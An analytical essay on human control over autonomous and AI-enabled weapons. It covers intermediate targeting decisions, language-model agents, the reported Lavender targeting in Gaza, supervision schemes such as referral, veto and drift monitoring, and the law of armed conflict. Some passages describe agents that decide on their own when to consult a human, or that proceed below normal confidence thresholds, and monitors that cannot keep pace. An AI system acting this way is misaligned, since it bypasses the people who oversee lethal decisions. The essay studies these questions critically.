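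Under the tracing condition, this might still count as control, because someone need only be "in the position to understand" the system, and the officer could have learned how automatic mode worked. But if several companies' systems interact in a way that nobody has tested, even a diligent officer would not be in that position.

### The argument against delegation

The case against leaving intermediate decisions to software can be set out in four steps:

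1. A person controls an attack only if he or she can judge the grounds for it.
2. Intermediate decisions determine which grounds and options that person sees.
3. When systems settle those decisions among themselves, the person cannot judge them.
4. So approving the last step is not control.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. An officer may have no idea why the software flagged a missile launcher and still be able to confirm on live video that it is a launcher. The critics' argument also needs the premise that nobody can judge the grounds for an attack without judging how they were selected. This is plausible when a missing fact could change the decision, so it is more plausible for a building in a city, where much depends on who is inside, than for a launcher in an empty desert.

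An officer who reasons perfectly can still be badly misled if software selects which reports to display. Suppose a headquarters has ten independent reports on a building that is equally likely to be a military post or a school. Eight reports describe activity that is twice as likely at a military post, and two describe activity that is ten times as likely at a school. Together they give odds of 2⁸ to 10², or 2.56 to 1, which is a 72% chance that the building is military. If the software shows the officer only five of the eight reports that favor a military post, the odds appear to be 2⁵ to 1, or 97%. An officer who knew that the software displayed only supporting reports would learn much less from seeing five of them, so knowing the selection rule helps even when the other reports stay hidden.

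#### Commanders already rely on staff

The claim that control requires judging the grounds looks too strict when applied to existing practice. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who interviewed military practitioners about targeting, gives an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Planners have already approved the target, estimated the civilian harm and chosen satellite-guided bombs. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law. The pilot flies to the area, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch, typically without seeing the target.

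This pilot has little control by the standard that Roff and Moyes apply to button-pressing. But intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander examined the target beforehand, so few people would say that nobody controlled the attack. An article in Just Security credits a fighter pilot with meaningful control even when the pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range using only sensor information. If both attacks are under human control, the person who approves the last step does not need to assess every reason for the attack personally, as long as other people have done so or the information is good enough.

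Critics can reply that staff, unlike software, can be questioned and held responsible. A commander can ask an analyst which reports she left out, and she may mention a doubt that nobody asked about. She also knows that hiding a report could end her career. A log can show what a program discarded if its designers made it keep that material and the commander thinks to look. A military can punish the people who built or approved the program, but they may work for several companies and may have finished the work years earlier.

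This reply identifies a real difference, but it overstates how much questioning happens in a headquarters. A commander with 1,000 targets to approve does not question 1,000 analysts. After the strike on the school at Minab, officials blamed human error, which the ability to question staff had evidently not been enough to catch. Replacing staff with software weakens control more where people had actually been questioning the staff than where they had already stopped.

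#### Limits set beforehand

A person who cannot follow systems' decisions in real time may still be able to judge the rules that govern those decisions. For example, a commander can limit a search to two hours and one stretch of desert, and allow attacks only on armoured vehicles. This undermines the third step of the argument, because the commander has judged the intermediate decisions as a class without seeing any of them.

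No commander can foresee every case, but tighter limits on a search's area and duration reduce the number of unforeseen cases. Suppose a tractor that the software would mistake for an armoured vehicle crosses each 100 square kilometres once every 50 hours on average. If these crossings are random, a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres has about a 4% chance of encountering one. A 24-hour search of 400 square kilometres would encounter about two on average, and has an 85% chance of encountering at least one. Both searches use the same rule about targets, but the commander can predict the outcome well only for the smaller, shorter one.

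Coordination makes control harder because a limit on each machine does not limit the group. If each of ten drones may make one attack near a village, the village can suffer ten attacks without any drone exceeding its limit. A commander who considered the drones one at a time has not judged whether ten attacks would be acceptable.

#### Consistency

Software may also apply a commander's criteria more faithfully than a tired crew. Suppose a crew misjudges 5% of 1,000 vehicles at random, making 50 errors, while software misjudges only lorries with cranes, which it always takes for missile launchers. If 20 of the vehicles are such lorries, the software makes 20 errors and does better overall. But the crew would misjudge only about one of those 20 lorries.

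Whether a system's consistent errors are preferable to a tired crew's depends on what the errors have in common. If the misclassified vehicles were all ambulances, a lower total would be a poor defence of the system. But someone who notices the system's fault can correct it for every future case, whereas a crew will be tired again the next night. Consistency gives a commander more control once people have found the faults, so it favours delegation mainly for systems with a long record in similar conditions.

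The argument against delegation is therefore strongest when software selects the evidence, the officer has no other source of information, and the limits are wide. It is weak for a ship's missile defence, where the targets are uncrewed and the danger lasts seconds.

### When, and by whom?

Those who want control during the attack include Article 36, Roff and Moyes, and the scholars Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, O'Connell and Asaro require a human decision close in time to each attack. This lets a person use information that was unavailable earlier, such as that a bus has just stopped beside the target. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls some versions of this position "bans in disguise", because they would never let anyone use an autonomous weapon autonomously. Those versions would have that effect, but Article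 36 openly supports a ban.

Wood holds that control can be fixed in advance. He compares an autonomous weapon with a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. If the owner wears a thick sweater on the day a sick colleague visits, the thermostat cools the room and the colleague may suffer. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood argues that the owner controlled it throughout and simply forgot a duty. He concludes that a weapon can extend its user's will even when nobody can reach it after launch, and he distinguishes such "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones.

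The thermostat example is persuasive because the owner knows what the device does and chooses the temperature it should aim for. A munition that searches a small area for one type of vehicle is similar. An agent that has to work out for itself what counts as a threat is much less similar, because its user has left part of the aim undecided. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) similarly allows machines to carry out moral decisions that people made beforehand with enough time and information, but not to make such decisions themselves. People will dispute whether ranking two suspected targets is a moral decision or a technical one. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests understanding control through command, which also shifts attention from the operator to earlier orders.

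Mark Roorda, an earlier advocate of advance control, argued that commanders would keep control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone to be present at the attack, but doubt that the procedures are enough. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to assess before releasing an autonomous weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone could switch it off in time, how easily an enemy could tamper with it, and the training of its operators. With ten weapons that exchange tasks, the general would also have to understand how they work in combination.

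Ekelhof argues that asking whether the operator has control may be the wrong question. In her account, control is distributed across the people, and sometimes the technologies, that set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons. The important question for her is whether the military organisation as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions. Her account fits the F-16 mission and usefully draws attention to intermediate decisions, which debates about who pulls the trigger tend to miss.

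The idea of distributed control is weak because it sets no minimum for human involvement. If twelve people prepare a target and a military replaces eleven of them with software, one a year, it can truthfully say each year that control is still distributed among those who remain. Ekelhof leaves room for a threshold of acceptable practice, but the idea of distribution does not provide one. There has to be a list of decisions that an identifiable person must make or at least be able to examine.

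All these positions assume that people's capacity for judgement stays stable when they work with machines, but others argue that the machine changes it. In 2021 Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts concluded from a study of air-defence systems that decades of automation had gradually reduced the operator's role and, with it, the level of human control that militaries regard as normal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results. In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, most participants gave way when a robot disagreed with them, which also suggests that machines can affect human judgement.

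AI systems can influence a commander's thinking without removing control, as staff, maps and doctrine already do. But practice with reliable software may erode the skill needed to catch its rare failures. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a system's output during an officer's first week with it, then planting the same kinds of error six months later. If officers caught fewer the second time, a control arrangement that worked when it was approved would no longer be working.

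### Do language-model agents end human judgment?

The most direct criticism of final approval is Jovana Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. She is also chief ethics officer of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems and has published a summary of the paper. She argues that agents built around large language models are incompatible with human judgement when armies use them to combine intelligence and manage battles in which people may die. She does not extend this claim to every military agent.

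She focuses on four features that make such agents useful. They start actions without approval, for example by sending another sensor when the evidence is poor. They interpret messy data, and might conclude that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph come from the same vehicle. They break a goal such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorder these as events unfold. They also keep a memory of past events, so an agent may treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush.

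Each feature moves a decision from a person to the agent. Davidovic then sets a modest test for human control, requiring someone's judgement to be part of the ordinary explanation of why an attack turned out as it did. The choice and interpretation of intelligence largely explain why a force struck one target rather than another. If an agent did that work, she argues, a person's final approval explains very little.

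She compares the person who approves to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer withheld, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

The analogy shows that one person can sign a decision that someone else has effectively determined, and that this problem is older than AI. If relying on selected evidence removed all judgement, no prosecutor who depended on the police would have any. The story is shocking because the officer hid a decisive fact. Courts guard against this by letting the defence present its own evidence, but a person whom software nominates as a target has no one to present evidence for them. The analogy therefore supports giving officers another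 way to find contrary evidence at least as much as it supports her conclusion that their judgement has become ineffectual.

The explanation for an attack also depends on the question being asked. An agent's choice of data may explain why aircraft hit one house and not its neighbour. A commander's decision may explain why the aircraft were bombing houses at all, or how many civilian deaths the force would accept. Davidovic recognises that the intentions behind a mission matter, but argues that agents would process those too. This is more concerning when orders are vague than when an order rules out attacks on houses.

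Davidovic's best point is that an AI agent can determine when a person is consulted. In an older system, programmers fix the confidence level below which the software must request human input. An agent may instead draw on a past case in which tree shade changed the apparent colour of a certain vehicle, and proceed without human input at a lower confidence level than usual. The officer cannot object, because the system never requested a decision. Davidovic adds that even if programmers write a rule for when to request input, the language model has to interpret it.

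Whether human control is still meaningful depends on the system's design. An ordinary program outside the model could stop every recommendation with a score below 0.9 without interpreting anything, though this rule achieves little if the model supplies the score itself. Davidovic proposes better testing and components that no language model interprets, which is in tension with her claim that the risk probably cannot be mitigated. Her argument is strongest against agents that control both the evidence and the decision to consult a person.

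She considers three objections. The first is that developers exercise judgement when they build and test an agent. She replies that the agent's goals and memory change, which leaves the developers' intentions too far from the outcome to explain it. The second is that people can monitor agents. She replies that there would be so many decisions that another AI would have to do the monitoring, and the human would then be judging whether the monitor works, not whether a target is legitimate. The third is that a person still takes the final decision, which she answers with the prosecutor example. Her reply about monitoring is convincing if people must supervise everything in real time. But a person could still examine a few nominated targets in full, which is feasible for a headquarters when the targets are buildings.

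The paper reports no experiment, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have gone with such agents. She uses Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform, as her model, but notes that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at its core. Researchers could test her central claim by giving one group of officers a target file assembled by an agent and another group all the underlying material, then comparing how often each approved the attack. A large difference would show that the agent's selection of material was determining outcomes.

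*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for Brazil's armed forces that has the structure she criticises. A coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents, and a human must approve any recommendation that could affect weapons. Each recommendation comes with a justification that an officer can trace to the sources consulted, which is better than a bare recommendation. But a list of consulted sources doesn't show which sources the agents ignored or which questions the coordinating agent never assigned.

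Davidovic regards a ban as unrealistic and recommends that governments stop treating human sign-off as a main safeguard. She is right to call sign-off "window dressing" when an officer can only accept or reject a summary. Armed forces could rely on other safeguards, as she suggests, or give the officer more information or options.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the hardest case because, according to the reports, people approved each target but their approval meant almost nothing. The main source is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% were correct,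 and received permission to use the list widely.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had few women in their ranks. Such a check would catch hardly any of the errors in a list of mostly men. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly 23 eight-hour days for 100 officers. More careful review therefore depended on staff and priorities as well as speed.

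The officers described other software used with Lavender. One program sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home. Another estimated how many people were inside by reducing the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. A house with ten pre-war residents in a half-empty district would count as holding five people, even if all ten had stayed or relatives had joined them. The sources said the man had sometimes left again before the bomb fell. An officer who approved the strike relied on a name, a location and a civilian count, each of which could be wrong for a different reason.

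The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's directives. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the officers spoke anonymously and a rule requiring independent examination does not show how analysts applied it under pressure.

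By the officers' account, the reviews fail Article 36's test because a person took a positive action but had little information about why the software had marked the man. If the military's account is accurate and analysts re-examined the intelligence, the same attacks could pass, regardless of how the names first came up.

Supporters of advance control would focus on the people who set the limits. Abraham's sources said that commanders chose the score above which Lavender marked someone and, in the first weeks, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, senior officers made the most important decisions beforehand and knew the approximate error rate. On this view, they may have had a great deal of control, and they bear more responsibility for the deaths than the officer who had 20 seconds. But "militant" is a much vaguer limit than a type of vehicle in a stretch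 of desert, because the software had to infer who was a militant from patterns in data.

Ekelhof's approach would mean examining all the steps together, including the data used to train Lavender, the permitted error rate, the alerts and the civilian estimates. It would count against the arrangement if each step depended on another to correct its errors. Those who think that machines reshape human agency would point to the officer who described himself as a stamp. They might add that he understood what had happened to his role, but this awareness did not restore his judgement.

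The case also weakens Davidovic's contrast between language-model agents and earlier software. Nothing in the reports suggests that Lavender was such an agent. If the officers are right, an ordinary scoring program and a demand for more targets were enough to make the final approval meaningless.

The rate at which analysts rejected Lavender's names would help to decide between the two accounts, but it does not appear to be public. If about 10% of the names were wrong, analysts who independently examined each one should have rejected a substantial number. A rejection rate near 10% would therefore support the military, while a rate close to zero would support the officers who said that they were approving a list.

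## How can people keep control over systems that coordinate at machine speed?

People can control a fast system without following every decision. They can set limits before it starts, make it wait for approval at chosen points, or watch for signs that it has gone wrong. Limits set in advance work without a radio link, but someone has to predict the situation correctly. Requiring approval during the mission lets people respond to surprises, but it takes time and attention.

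*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) sets out five patterns of control: real-time control by one person, real-time control by a team, exact instructions given beforehand, goals given beforehand, and teamwork in which people and machines adjust to each other. The paper considers teamwork out of reach for now. It argues that high speed, radio silence, poor communication links and large numbers favour control in advance, while unpredictable and risky surroundings favour control in real time. These conclusions rest on reasoning, not experiment, but they explain why no single arrangement is enough, since a swarm over a defended city would face all of these conditions at once.

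### Limits set before the mission

Mission limits restrict a system's area, duration, target types and permitted actions. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a given signature, then attacks it. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the user only has to foresee what might happen in those two hours, and that the weapon was not designed for use in cities.

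The user has to trust the software to keep to the limits, which is harder when jamming stops a drone from knowing where it is. The user's forecast also has to be right. In one of TNO's examples, an operator plans a low flight over a village that avoids its sacred buildings, but the drone could meet an unexpected funeral procession. The operator would then have lost control even though the drone followed every instruction. Limits also reduce flexibility, because a target can escape by driving out of the area.

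Preset limits have better evidence behind them than the other advance arrangements, since navies have used close-in guns with such limits for decades. But a limit restricts only what it covers. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, people programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and software chose the object to hit, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. The maker of the drones reportedly used near Bakhmut described an even looser arrangement: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). A limit on area alone is adequate only if no civilian, and no soldier trying to surrender, could be inside.

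Groups of drones need a limit on their total number of attacks. Suppose a commander allows two attacks near a village and ten drones keep a shared count. If two drones lose contact with each other after the first attack, each may count one attack remaining and carry it out, bringing the total to three. The commander could instead give two particular drones permission for one attack each before take-off. Jamming could not raise the total, but if the enemy shot down one of those drones, its permission would be lost too.

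### Command by intent

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to extend mission command to machines, giving each one an aim and a risk threshold. In their fictional example, a wounded soldier needs surgery and no aircraft can reach the unit, so the commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses one with partial cover and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report back if the risk of detection rises or a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the order so the commander can check it.

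On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3% to the trip, so it doesn't request approval. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's request for approval doesn't reach the commander, so it starts the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

The paper treats this as good initiative, and on a 60-minute journey the vehicle would exceed its limit by only 72 seconds. But the limit stopped working when the link failed, so commanders have to decide beforehand which limits a machine may exceed when the link is down. A flexible limit makes sense for an ambulance because waiting could kill the patient, but a flexible limit on an armed vehicle's targets would let an enemy loosen it by jamming the radio.

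This arrangement requires more trust than fixed limits do, because the machine has to interpret an aim as well as stay within a boundary, but it lets the machine adapt without consulting a person. Some officers support it, including Lieutenant General Donovan, who wanted people to command drones in plain language. The evidence is limited, however. Hepworth and colleagues report no trials and note that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires. A better test would change the circumstances after the commander gives an order and compare the machine's choice with what the commander would have wanted.

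### Advance control directives

Devitt adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In her version, a commander works through a mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The commander then signs a document that states what the system may do in which conditions, which risks are acceptable, who is responsible for each function, and what records the system must keep.

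The simulation can run at a speed that suits people. At one-thirtieth of normal speed, a two-second exchange between a ship and a missile lasts a minute, which gives people time to discuss each choice. Weeks of undersea surveillance can be sped up. Devitt also wants directives to cover failures to act. For example, limits on area and time would not settle whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

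The commander has to trust that the simulation resembles the mission. Preparation is slow, and Devitt expects the first directive for each weapon to take a lot of work, though later ones could reuse much of it. No directive can list every combination of conditions, so each directive needs a rule for the cases it doesn't list. "Hold fire and report" would be a safe rule for a search drone, but a ship under attack could be sunk if it followed it. The idea is still a proposal, and Australia, Devitt's case study, has not committed to it.

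### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A referral rule lets software settle clear cases and send the rest to a person. The software might refer a case when its score is low, when two sub-systems disagree, or when conditions differ from those in testing. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian patrol vessel, works roughly like this. Devitt reports that it sails by itself until it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision, and then a remote operator takes over.

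Suppose software labels 200 tracks an hour and refers the 20 it is least certain about to a person. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes ten minutes. If the software makes ten errors and six are among the referred tracks, the person can correct at most six and never sees the other four, which the software labeled with more confidence. Enemies will try to cause such confident errors. Devitt describes a sensor that reports a truck with 95% confidence when it is looking at cardboard wheels.

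One remedy is to also review ten random tracks each hour from the 180 that the software rated high-confidence, which takes another five minutes. The sample has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the four errors in any given hour, and about a two-in-three chance of including an error over five hours. These checks would probably reveal a lasting fault during a shift, but too late for tracks on which someone had already acted.

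The operator still has to trust the software's estimate of its own uncertainty, and the rule has to state what the system does while it waits. If an AI agent does the work, a separate program should apply the rule.

### Supervision with a veto

Under a veto, the system acts unless someone stops it. This costs no speed, but it works only if the supervisor has time to look. If 20 engagements arise in five minutes and a proper review takes 30 seconds, one supervisor can review

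300 seconds ÷ 30 seconds = 10.

The other ten go ahead without review. Reviewing ten is the best case. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to switch between engagements, the number reviewed falls to seven. If eight engagements arise at the start of a minute and the system carries them out at the end of it, the supervisor can review only two.

| Remedy | Result in the example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
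| Add a second supervisor | Both together can review all 20 if they arrive evenly | Staff, and time to agree who reviews what |
| Allow half as many engagements | One supervisor can review all ten | Ten possible targets |
| Approve groups of four, at a minute per group | One supervisor can cover all 20 | Separate review of each target |
| Do not fire without approval | Ten engagements get a review and the other ten do not happen | Ten targets or, in missile defence, possibly the ship |

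Approving targets in groups is riskier than it looks. If each target has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a group of four has about an 8% chance of including at least one mistake. If the system does not fire by default, the operator must approve a strike for it to go ahead, rather than veto it to stop it. This default has little downside when the target is a building.

Adding supervisors helps only if armed forces can find enough of them. TNO's example of team control is the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft. The team for a single Reaper often includes a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. At that ratio, 100 drones would need 400 people. In DARPA's exercise, one commander directed more than 100 vehicles but was overloaded for short periods, when unreviewed engagements would accumulate. People can also be slow to use a veto, as the carrier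 group's watch officer was when the cruiser Gettysburg fired on American jets.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, research for NATO by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, describes six conditions for human control. The person needs a real choice, some means of changing the system's behaviour, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A NATO group turned these into draft requirements that a system can be tested against, with blanks for each project to fill in. One requires "[sufficient time]" to understand, decide and act. In the example, a project could set this at 30 seconds per engagement. A system that produced 20 engagements in five minutes for one supervisor would then fail, because it would allow only 15 seconds for each.

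### Watching for patterns of error

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that people are least reliable when they override a machine at the last moment. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, but most white vans are harmless. He thinks doctrine should specify in advance how to weigh a missed threat against an attack on innocent people, because a soldier under pressure will not weigh them consistently.

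This weighing can be put as a number. If a policy treats killing the people in a harmless van as four times as bad as letting a real bomb through, an attack is justified only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4, so p > 0.8,

where p is the probability that the van is a threat. The software's score may not be that probability, as the cardboard wheels show.

Under Santoro's proposal, operators would stop judging single cases and watch for drift in the system's behaviour. For example, a classifier might normally label 2% of tracks hostile, or ten in every 500. An alarm set to sound at 20 hostile labels per 500 tracks would rarely go off by chance. If a fault doubled the rate to 4%, the alarm would have about an even chance of sounding within 500 tracks. By then, the classifier would have labelled about ten harmless objects hostile. That is a good result if an officer still checks each label before anybody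 fires, but if every label led to an attack, there would be about ten attacks on harmless objects.

Monitoring therefore doesn't slow the system down, but people have to trust each result until a pattern emerges. They also have to work out what the pattern means, because hostile labels also increase during a real attack. Santoro gives no data on how well operators would do this.

### Should soldiers keep the final decision?

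In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Ranger platoon leader Ramos argues against removing people from decisions to kill. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

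He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would not let it decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he believes telling these apart takes judgement that no amount of data can give a machine.

His own case is weak evidence for this, since a trained leader with good information still made the wrong decision. Santoro similarly argues that an exhausted soldier can fail in an unfamiliar situation as easily as a model can. But Santoro's argument depends on the person knowing no more than the system. A soldier in the street may hear a mother calling the child, while a supervisor watching the drone's video learns nothing that the software doesn't already have. It is worth leaving the final decision to a person when they have their own source of information.

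The two men also partly agree. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but he objects to their use in close combat on the ground. Other officers expect more delegation in ground combat too. The retired general Mick Ryan, whom Devitt cites, imagines a task force of hundreds of people with several thousand robots. With 300 people and 3,000 robots, each person would have to oversee ten robots, even if nobody had other duties. Younger soldiers may resist being directed by machines. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people.

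### The handler

Wood compares the operator of an opaque AI system to a dog handler. A handler cannot see why a dog does something, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood believes that pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their machines. Training also affects how a dog carries out an order. A hunting dog told to fetch will run straight at the object, whereas a guide dog will first keep its owner out of danger. A good handler knows which kind of dog they have and when to "take off the leash".

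In this model, trust comes more from familiarity than from explanations, though Wood thinks some technical knowledge helps. Building that trust takes months of training with one system, and an armed force cannot easily move handlers to another. Wood relies on an analogy and on research about animals, and he notes that even with pets, owners can often sense that something is wrong without being able to predict what the animal will do.

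Handlers are also slow to learn how a system behaves in rare conditions. If a certain kind of fog occurs on one mission in 100, a handler with 50 missions has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of never having seen the system in it. Unlike a dog, software can change overnight, and an update may make the handler's experience misleading for every copy at once. A handler who knows ten drones individually may also be surprised by how they divide work as a group.

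Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing control whenever a model is retrained, moved to new surroundings, or connected to other systems. They warn that people can control each system and still lose control of the combination. They also want units to report any loss of control after a mission so that designers and trainers can act on it. An armed force could combine reassessment with Wood's model by letting handlers ground an updated system until they have worked with it again.

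### What the screen has to show

A person who reviews a target late in the process sees the combined result of several systems. According to the NATO work, this person should know where the information came from, how good it is, and why the system made its recommendation. For linked systems, the display therefore has to count observations, not reports. If Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners were watching the same figures, their two reports described one sighting. A useful label might read "hostile: two programs, one radar".

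The display also has to show disagreement. If one classifier gives a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile and another gives 30%, an average of 60% hides the conflict. The officer needs both numbers and the reason for the difference, such as a camera that cannot see through smoke. The screen should also distinguish "no reply" from "our receiver is not working". Gettysburg's crew did not know that theirs was not working.

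Finally, the officer needs to know what has changed since approval. If the officer approves an attack on a lorry at 14:02 and a bus stops beside it at 14:06, the software should cancel the approval and highlight the bus. Minor changes should not cancel it, or the officer would have to keep approving the same target. A commander could set the rule in advance, for example that approval lapses if the target moves more than 200 metres or a new person appears within range of the blast. Each renewal takes another 30 seconds, so a lorry in a busy street might never keep a valid approval, which would be a good reason not to attack it there.

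All this information takes time to read. Devitt cites research finding that describing uncertainty to commanders can delay their decisions, and that training with uncertain information beforehand can speed those decisions up. She suggests showing a probability as a range. When there are only seconds to decide, the screen should show conflicts and changes first and keep the rest one click away. Each project can choose its own layout under the NATO requirements.

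### Which arrangement suits which decision?

| Decision | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Matching radar echoes and pointing sensors | Pattern monitoring, since nobody can check each one and most errors are reversible |
| Classifying tracks | Referral of uncertain cases, plus a random sample of the others |
| Scouting, relaying messages and moving casualties | Command by intent, with fixed points for reporting back |
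| Firing at incoming missiles | Limits or a directive set in advance, with a veto to stop further launches after a mistake |
| Attacking a building | Approval of each target, with no attack by default |
| Attacking vehicles beyond radio range | Narrow limits, in a place where civilians are very unlikely to be |
| Using a particular system on a particular day | A handler who knows the current version |

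None of these arrangements covers machines that attack people in a populated area after losing contact with their operators. Nobody can approve the target in time or write a reliable rule beforehand for telling a fighter from a bystander. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons directed against people.

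They also do not cover fast exchanges between opposing forces, because one side's limits do not bind the other side's software. The third gap is very broad orders. Van Diggelen and colleagues rule out control through goals such as "win the battle", which are too broad for anyone to predict what the machine will do. In all three cases, a commander can dependably keep control only by choosing not to launch the system.

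## What do law and policy require, and who is responsible?

The law of armed conflict applies to software that helps people choose targets, but its duties fall on people and states, not machines. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. When linked systems kill the wrong people, an investigator can usually find somebody to blame, but that person is often not the operator who approved the attack.

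### Duties when planning an attack

Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) is the fullest treaty statement of these rules. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but the core of the rules is also customary law, which binds all states.

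Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Several intermediate decisions inform these judgements.

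| Intermediate decision | Legal question it affects |
|---|---|
| Classifying a track or a building | Is the target military? |
| Counting the people nearby | How much civilian harm should the attacker expect? |
| Ranking targets | How much military advantage would the attack bring? |
| Choosing the weapon and the time | Would another choice harm fewer civilians? |
| Deciding whether an approval has lapsed | Does someone have to call off the attack? |

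Matching radar echoes and pointing sensors supply facts for all of these questions, though they answer none of them directly. An error on one legal question can also cause an error on another. For example, a commander might judge an attack on a mobile command post proportionate even though it will probably kill two civilians. If the classifier has mistaken an ordinary supply lorry for the command post, the estimate of two deaths may be right, but the judgement of proportionality may still be wrong because the commander has overestimated the military advantage.

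The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not define doubt as a probability. The officer therefore has to weigh the uncertainty, and software that shows the word "combatant" without its score of 60% hides that uncertainty.

The law permits a great deal of delegation, provided that people use whatever time and information they have. Lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. For example, a captain with eight seconds to decide may rely on a label that a headquarters with two hours would have to check against the video.

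### Reviewing one part of a network

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded diplomats in March that this review is an obligation. The United States reviews its weapons too, under its own rules.

A single component is hard to review when its behaviour depends on what other systems send it. Suppose a classifier labels anything faster than 300 metres per second as a missile, and its maker tests it with a radar whose speed measurements have a typical error of 10 metres per second. The classifier would mislabel an airliner flying at 260 metres per second only if the radar overstated its speed by more than 40 metres per second, four times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution,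 this happens about once in 30,000 measurements.

A year later, the navy connects the classifier to a second radar with a typical error of 40 metres per second. The same airliner's measured speed now crosses the threshold about once in six measurements. Nobody has changed the classifier, and everything in its legal review is still true.

Reviewers could prevent this by approving the classifier only for speed data with a typical error of at most 10 metres per second. Such a condition works for problems someone has thought to measure. It would not reveal that two radars create false targets for each other, so a state also has to review the combination of systems it plans to use, and review it again when the combination changes.

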